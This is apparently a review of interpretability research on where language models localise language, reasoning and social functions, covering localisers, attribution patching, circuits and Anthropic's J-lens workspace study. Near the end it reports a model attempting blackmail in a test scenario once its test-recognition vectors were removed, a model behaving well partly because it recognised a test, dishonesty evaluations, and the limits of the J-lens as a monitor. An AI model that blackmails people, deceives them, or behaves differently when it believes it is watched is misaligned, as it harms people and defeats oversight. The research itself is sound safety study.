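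The t-score partly protects against this, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But one of these outliers can still have a high t, and a random 1% of units will usually miss it. The results for Gemma 2B are consistent with this concern. Removing a random 0.5% of its units left the score at 68.9%, but removing a random 1% lowered it to 60.3%, possibly because one of the three random draws included an unusually sensitive unit. A fairer control would choose random units whose activations are as large as those of the language units.

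### Localisers for reasoning

To choose units for mathematics, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared 100 hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, with numbers up to 20. They then tested ten models on multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the chosen units work like the multiple demand network, removing them should reduce performance most on the hardest questions. The researchers saw evidence of specialised units for mathematics in three models and for theory of mind in four.

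Even the positive results for mathematics are hard to interpret. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing the chosen units lowered accuracy from 40% to 32%, while removing random units did not lower it. But accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by only 5 on the hardest, the reverse of what the comparison with the brain predicts. The model had started at 32% on the hardest questions, where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy there could not fall much further. Several other models scored between 25% and 30% overall before the researchers removed anything, which is so close to guessing that removing units can't show which ones matter.

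In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 11 language models and five vision-language models (which also take images), ranging from 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They used the same kinds of localiser for mathematics and theory of mind, and again set 1% of the units to zero. As controls, they zeroed random units and the units with the lowest activations.

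On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, removing the chosen units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls. On one mathematical benchmark, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage. This may be because activations in the residual stream can be far below zero, so setting them to zero can be a large change.

The localisers also failed to separate theory of mind from mathematics. On all three benchmarks, removing the mathematics units harmed theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues suggest the narrow stimuli as one possible reason. The theory-of-mind localiser has only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to find the network in a person's brain but may be too few for a language model, and the mathematics localiser contains only addition and subtraction.

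### Estimating each neuron's effect

A localiser picks units by how they respond, but a unit can respond strongly without affecting the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead picked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote each problem in two versions with different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Activation patching between the two versions would measure a neuron's effect directly, but testing every neuron would take far too long because their models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each.

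Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It needs a run on each version and one backward pass, as in back-propagation. The estimate for neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original problem and zᵢ′ is its activation on the alternative. L is the score of the original's right answer minus the score of the alternative's right answer, and ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "The keys on the table" and 1 for "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises L, the score of "are" minus the score of "is", by 0.2. The neuron's attribution is then (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

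The formula works well on the toy network from the first section, with L as the weighted sum that decides the answer. When the shape changes from a circle to a square, h1 and h3 each change by 2 and have a weight of 0.5, so each has an attribution of 1. The colour unit h2 scores zero because it doesn't affect the sum, and the constant unit h4 scores zero because it never changes. Deleting either h1 or h3 alone changes no answer, but attribution patching still detects each of them because it measures the sum and not just its sign.

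The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs z − 2 when z is above 2 and zero otherwise. If z falls from 3 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the estimated fall is 2 because the estimate uses the slope at 3 for the whole change. Han and colleagues therefore followed the estimates with real interventions.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks, which they sorted by the brain network that each task probably engages:

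- **Language:** 8 tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- **Formal reasoning:** 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- **Physical reasoning:** 9 tasks, such as judging whether a rubber duck or an iron chain will float.
- **Social reasoning:** 9 tasks, such as judging how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

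These percentages are easier to judge as shares of one task's neurons. If two tasks have 2,000 neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 457, or 23% of each set. An overlap of 3.0% means they share about 117, or 6%. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. So tasks in the same domain mostly use different top neurons, but tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance.

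Han and colleagues then intervened on the top neurons for one task, the source, while the model ran on another task, the target. They replaced those neurons' activations with the values the same neurons have on the target's alternative version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results for each domain, and its last two columns show how many points accuracy fell when the source task came from that domain.

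| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average fall of 25.9 points within domains is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average fall would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, which is still a large difference. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. Swapping neurons chosen for other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as swapping neurons chosen for other social tasks did.

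The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They repeated the interventions with the top 5% in only one model, where accuracy fell by 43 points within domains and by almost 17 across them. The neurons with the strongest effects are therefore fairly specific to a domain, much more so than the many neurons with weaker effects.

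### Shared topics and shared wording

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention materials and objects, and social ones mention people and feelings. A model that sorted the problems by topic might show the same pattern without any specialised reasoning.

Han and colleagues first tested this by repeating the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the others. It preferred the right answer for both versions in 77% of the language pairs, compared with 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else, but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

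This shows that the tasks and the method don't produce the four domains in every model. It is weaker evidence against sorting by topic, because GPT-2 also differs from the six large models in size and in how well it represents the meaning of a text. If GPT-2 processes the two versions of a problem almost identically, its attributions may also be mostly noise.

The second test grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by shared neurons. A score of 1 meant that a grouping matched the four domains perfectly, and 0 meant that it matched no better than chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. But this excess was about a third as large after controlling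 for sentence meaning as after controlling for most of the simpler measures, so similar content probably accounts for some of the overlap.

Neither test rules out an effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two solved examples and asks for a one-word label, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Neurons that help the model copy the right label from the examples could look like neurons for physical reasoning. The model relied on many of the same neurons for sums in digits and sums spelled out in words, which is some evidence against this. Putting the physical problems into several formats would test it directly.

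### How much of the result is built in?

Choosing neurons for their estimated effect on a task and then showing that they affect that task is partly circular. If the estimates are any good, swapping the top neurons has to lower accuracy, so a drop would confirm the estimates without showing whether the neurons serve a wider ability. Han and colleagues therefore left out every case in which the source and target were the same task.

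The transfer to other tasks in the domain is the informative result. Neurons chosen for adding numbers need not matter for predicting what a computer program prints, so if they do, the two tasks probably share some processing. Transfer between more similar tasks is less informative. For example, four of the formal tasks are addition and subtraction with two or three numbers, in digits or in words, and one would expect the same neurons to matter for all four.

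The swap also makes the fall larger because it replaces the neurons' information with information that favours the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared the swap with setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activation. For formal reasoning, accuracy on other tasks in the domain fell by 32.9 points with the swap, 6.2 with zero and 8.0 with the average. The model can therefore solve most of these problems without useful information from the chosen neurons. These neurons strongly influence the answer when they carry false information, but they are far from the only place where the model does formal reasoning.

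Like any patching, the swap misses neurons that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that help the model parse every sentence. The fall of only 0.5 points for language neurons therefore shows that they don't carry what distinguishes the two answers in a reasoning problem, but reasoning may still need them.

The results of setting neurons to zero partly close this gap. Setting the top language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on tasks in other domains. In one example, Han and colleagues set a larger group of language neurons, the top 5%, to zero and asked the model how heat affects a rubber band. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they instead set its physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

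### Why the two methods disagree

Jamaa and colleagues couldn't separate mathematics from theory of mind, while Han and colleagues separated four domains, though social reasoning stood out less clearly. The two studies differ at almost every step.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose units | Difference in response | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Units | Numbers in the residual stream after each layer | Neurons inside each layer |
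| Stimuli for choosing units | Easy and hard sums; ten stories of each kind | 204 to 2,664 pairs of problems per task |
| Share of units changed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Change | Set to zero | Swapped for the value on the alternative problem |

Model size can't explain the disagreement, since both studies included models with more than 70 billion parameters. The type of ablation can't fully explain it either, because Han and colleagues still found a separation in Qwen2.5-32B when they set neurons to zero.

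The choice of unit probably matters a great deal. A single number in the residual stream can contain contributions from many unrelated processes, so setting it to zero disturbs all of them. The evidence in the previous section suggests that a neuron inside a layer is likely to be more specific.

The two ways of choosing units also pick out different things. A localiser that compares hard sums with easy ones finds units that are more active when the task is demanding, and it may also find units that respond to three-digit numbers. In Han's pairs, both sums are about equally hard, so a unit that only signals difficulty has nearly the same activation on both and gets an attribution close to zero. The method instead finds neurons carrying the content that decides between the two answers. A network could have separate neurons for that content and still use shared units whenever a problem is difficult.

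None of these studies tested the differences between them one at a time. A further study could use a localiser to choose neurons inside the layers, then test them with Han's tasks and swaps. If the domains separated again, the kind of unit would explain the earlier failure to separate them. If they didn't, the likely cause would be choosing units by their response.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics

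Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, kept the localiser but improved the stimuli. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. They started with materials from four brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items. Some pairs of items are very closely matched. In one pair, both items use a story in which a computer error changes Nora's fair offer to Ben into an offer of one euro, and Ben rejects it. The question in one item is about what Ben believes about Nora, and in the other it is about how much money Ben will have.

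Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks at 0.68. Because this could simply mean that better models are better at both, the researchers used eight localisers, built from the new items, to find theory-of-mind units in 20 of the models and set them to zero. On average, this lowered accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks, and by more than setting to zero the same number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of item. It did not reliably lower accuracy on general language tests.

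These results are weak evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, removing the theory-of-mind units had an effect of 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. These effects exceeded the control by only 0.06 and 0.07, so most of the damage didn't depend on which units were removed. Removing the theory-of-mind units also didn't reliably hurt pragmatics more than general language.

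The localisers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Only those based on false beliefs and on economic games like Nora's clearly did more damage than their controls. The one based on what speakers intend, which seems closest to pragmatics, did not clearly do more damage.

The shared units may not be specific to reasoning about minds either. In some further tests, removing them had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to remember where things are and how they have changed. To know where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to remember where he left them, where they are now, and what he has seen. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking. Their work shows that better stimuli can make localisers more informative about social reasoning, though the specific effects remain small.

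### Does language have one location?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the words and grammar right, which the brain's language network does in humans. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning and knowledge. If models are organised like the brain, formal tasks should share parts of the model that functional tasks don't use.

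Hanna and colleagues tested this in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks included giving the plural of a made-up word, and their five functional tasks included remembering which box contains an apple and naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons that is enough to do the task. They estimated the effect of every connection with a refined form of attribution patching and added the strongest connections until the circuit was good enough. To test a circuit, they kept its connections intact and gave all the others their values from an altered input. The measure is

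faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_full − m_altered),

where each m is the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 0.8, and on the altered input its preference is −0.8. A circuit that gives 0.56 has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6 = 0.85, the level that Hanna and colleagues required.

Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. Differences in circuit size limit these figures. For example, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for naming an object's colour contained 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

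Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task with another task's circuit. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Overlap counts weak and strong connections equally, so circuits could share the few connections that matter most while differing in many minor ones.

Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation between language tasks and other tasks. Language tasks overlapped by 9.9% with each other and by 1.0% with other tasks. Han and colleagues could distinguish single neurons, whereas Hanna and colleagues treated each layer's whole block of neurons as one component, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block would seem to share it.

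The choice of tasks may matter just as much. Five of Han's eight language tasks test some form of agreement, as when "these" requires "dishes" instead of "dish", while Hanna's formal tasks were more varied. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports that different forms of agreement share neurons. That would explain much of the overlap in Han's study without showing that all of language is in one place. A stronger test would be to look for transfer between very different language tasks, such as from making verbs agree to knowing that a rose is a flower.

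## How does the rest of the network gain access to a local representation?

Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits, which consist of connections as well as components. Lists of important neurons, like those Han and colleagues compared across tasks, don't show which later components use the neurons' output. Two components may receive the same information while only one uses it. To find out which one does, researchers have to change what one component passes to another without changing its other connections.

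### The readers of a repeated name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a single connection. To test whether a later head B uses the output of an earlier head A, one proceeds as follows:

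1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a similar one with three different names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original again with A's output from the other sentence. Hold every other head at its original value, and record the input that B now receives.
3. Run the original once more, giving B the recorded input, and let the later layers finish as usual.
4. Measure how much the margin between "Mary" and "John" has changed.

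Ordinary patching of A would have changed what every later component receives from A, so it couldn't have shown whether B was the component that mattered.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the three name-copying heads whose backups Gong and colleagues later looked for, then tested which earlier heads affect where these three attend. They found four, which pass on information about which name appeared twice. This information makes the copying heads attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary". Still earlier heads detect the repetition. The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. It preserves 87% of the average margin between the right and the wrong name when all the other heads are set to their average activations.

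Newer circuit tracing follows directions instead of whole attention heads, because one head can carry several kinds of information. To build an attribution graph, researchers break down the activations on one prompt into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and estimate how much each feature adds to later features and to the output. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin".

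Each graph describes a single prompt. It can show which features caused an output in that context, but not what an activation generally disposes the model to say, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for representations that could affect what a model says later, including those with no effect on the next word. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final layer's stream at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. For each number in the earlier stream, it gives the rate at which every number in the final stream changes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this table:

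J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at t or any later position t′. The average runs over such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, one calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

Jh estimates what the activation h will contribute to the final stream, and norm rescales it. W is the model's table for turning the final stream into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

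Averaging matters because a representation has different effects in different contexts. Suppose we move the activations slightly along a direction that represents spiders and measure how the scores of two words change. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Change for "spider" | Change for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| The animal that spins webs is the | 0.8 | 0 |
| A tarantula is a large | 0.6 | 0 |
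| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Someone who had only the last prompt would conclude that the direction stands for "8". The average correctly identifies it with "spider".

Two older methods do the same job less well. The logit lens leaves out J and treats every activation as if it came from the final layer, which works only in late layers. The tuned lens learns the translation that best predicts the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" in almost all of them.

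### What the J-space is

The method also gives every token a direction in each layer, called its J-lens vector, which on average raises that token's score. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in non-negative amounts.

The J-space is not a separate group of units. There are more tokens than dimensions, and together the J-lens vectors can produce any activation in the residual stream. The J-space is small only because it limits how many of these vectors can be combined at once. In the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions, sums of the directions A, B and C can reach every point in the plane, but using only one direction at a time reaches just three lines running out from the centre.

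Gurnee and colleagues swap one concept for another by measuring how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.2 of "French", it contains 0.2 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French" after the swap, and nothing else about it changes.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel without access to each other's results. Information becomes widely available when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read. To test whether the J-space functions like such a workspace, they checked whether the model can report the J-space's contents, change them on instruction, reason with them and use them for many purposes,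 and whether it can do routine processing without them. They take no position on whether a model with a workspace has experiences.

### Reports and silent steps

In the self-report test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "Rugby". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, explains the swap by comparison with a scoreboard. If the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere, as a scoreboard records points, editing it would not change the answer.

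This result follows partly from the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect steps the model never puts into words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

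Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", started to work earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the answer. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Other directions might carry the same concepts equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for concepts by averaging activations instead of using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

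| Part swapped | New item reaches the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changes as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the directions' variance in the reporting test and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning test, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest had an effect mainly because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space.

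Instructions also changed what the J-space contained. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the instructions didn't mention it.

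### One representation, some uses

If many processes read the same workspace, a single change to it should alter the answers to many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" there changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, which were only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions the model uses.

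Some uses of a concept did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never mentioned its language, followed by various tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
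| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was nearly the same for all eight passages tested. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, so a researcher who saw "Spanish" could not have told from the reading alone whether the model's answer depended on it.

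The swap affected only the tokens of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by attending to the passage itself, where the J-space still contained "Spanish". Another experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the J-space at every position. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line.

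When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. The network therefore represents line length outside the J-space well enough to break lines. It produces a version inside the J-space when a question requires one, so access in this case depends on the task as well as on the information.

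### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the intact model was about to output, to avoid removing the answer itself.

The model could still judge whether a review was positive, find answers in a passage, tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When the researchers applied the ablation to the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what the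 J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

These results fit a division between routine and flexible processing, but not perfectly. The model could still choose the right answer to a factual question from a list, yet it did much worse on TriviaQA, where it had to answer factual questions without a list. Most of the tasks it did worse on require it to produce its own words. The researchers spared only the words most likely to come next, so the ablation may also have removed words the model was preparing to produce a little later. This could explain some of the damage to sonnets and translations even if the model's reasoning was intact.

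### Depth, capacity and readers

Besides these five functions, Gurnee and colleagues tested three structural properties: whether the J-space occupies a limited range of layers, holds a limited amount, and is read by unusually many parts of the network.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, it showed concepts that persisted from one token to the next. In this range, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In the last few layers, the J-lens showed the next word.

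These vectors represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space once it had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The J-space seems to have represented the category by activating many of its members.

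To look for parts of the network that read these representations, the researchers measured how strongly the next block of neurons responds to a direction, compared with a random one. In the middle layers, it responded about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Its response to the directions that single neurons write to was roughly the same as to random ones. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. When they removed these heads, only 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25 in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

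This evidence shows that many components could read J-lens vectors and that some heads carry the vectors between positions. It doesn't identify the circuit that turns "French" into "Bonjour", whereas Wang and colleagues did identify one for the repeated name.

### Training on answers the model never gives

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" When the model replied, its context included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how the company's models should behave. The researchers then deleted the principles and trained the model to give the same reply without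 them. Training rewarded only the reply, not how the model carried out the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on its progress after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim to deceive the user, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

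After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered. On the first test, removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement seems to depend on these vectors. The result of the second test is less clear. Removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase is probably unrelated to the training.

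### Is it a global workspace?

Anthropic invited three groups of outside researchers to assess the study and published their responses together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the study a landmark but find important differences between language models and the brain. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing spread of activity. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space.

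Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, the activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of all-or-nothing representation but still consider ignition incompletely demonstrated.

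The lack of recurrence is harder to reconcile with the theory. The brain keeps information in the workspace by passing signals around loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. Successive layers can partly replace repeated processing, and the model can read its own output when it produces the next token, but its activity stops when there is nothing to process. The theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model.

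Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test that separates two uses of one concept. The model reads about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then has to name either the country they suggest or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. The early representation therefore matters for suppressing the word, and the late one for saying it.

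Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the workspace does in global workspace theory. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules.

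The evidence for a single stream is suggestive but incomplete. A method that selects directions for their effects on future words will tend to find influential ones, even if each works by a different route. The heads that carry J-lens vectors score well on average, but each may carry only part of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows what causes information to enter the J-space, which is the most important gap for the question of access.

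They also concede that the J-lens finds only concepts named by a single token, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately. Nor can it show how concepts relate to one another. If it reads "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show what has eight legs. Some readings make no sense to people, and the noise in the early layers may be a failure of the lens. Butlin and colleagues therefore suggest that the J-space may only approximate the model's real workspace, if it has one. They think the results should make people somewhat more open to the possibility that language models have experiences, but they remain very uncertain about it.

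### A partial replication

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. He and his colleagues reproduced the results on words in different languages and on misspelled words. Swaps in the reporting test had a weak effect in the right direction, and the range of workspace layers was less distinct than in Claude.

The results on reasoning were weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment could not show that the model had used the intermediate concept first. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions may be closely related. The findings on planned rhymes and mental arithmetic did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is less capable.

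Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the overall evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens reads imperfectly. Factual recall shows why such a memory would help. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before later text determines which of them are relevant. If many circuits may use "basketball", it is efficient for them all to read it from the same direction. This advantage doesn't apply when a circuit passes information to only one other circuit, so the J-lens could miss that information.

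Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The team also found that these tokens appeared in the J-lens on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse whose genre was still unclear, a result the original study had not reported. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. This preliminary result suggests that some directions may represent a process the model is about to carry out, though steering can also disrupt a model in less specific ways.

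Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour, which other methods would then have to check. In the blackmail scenario from the section on changing a component's content, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, it did so in 13, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But Nanda points out that removing the vectors may only have stopped it from writing such words, and what it writes affects what it does next. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space as line-breaking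 does.

### Can a model report its own states?

Reporting a representation is one way of using it, but in a conversation an accurate report and a plausible invention can look the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem with concept injection, in experiments that first appeared in 2025. Lindsey added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and compared the model's report with this change. In some cases the model detected the change and named the concept. Some models could also distinguish text they had intended to write from text that someone else had put into their answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

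Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test to find out how a concept reaches the model's report. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read the question. The model later reported "lightning" without having said the word earlier in its answer. Removing the attention heads that carry J-lens vectors lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it. These heads therefore seem to be part of the route from the representation to the report.

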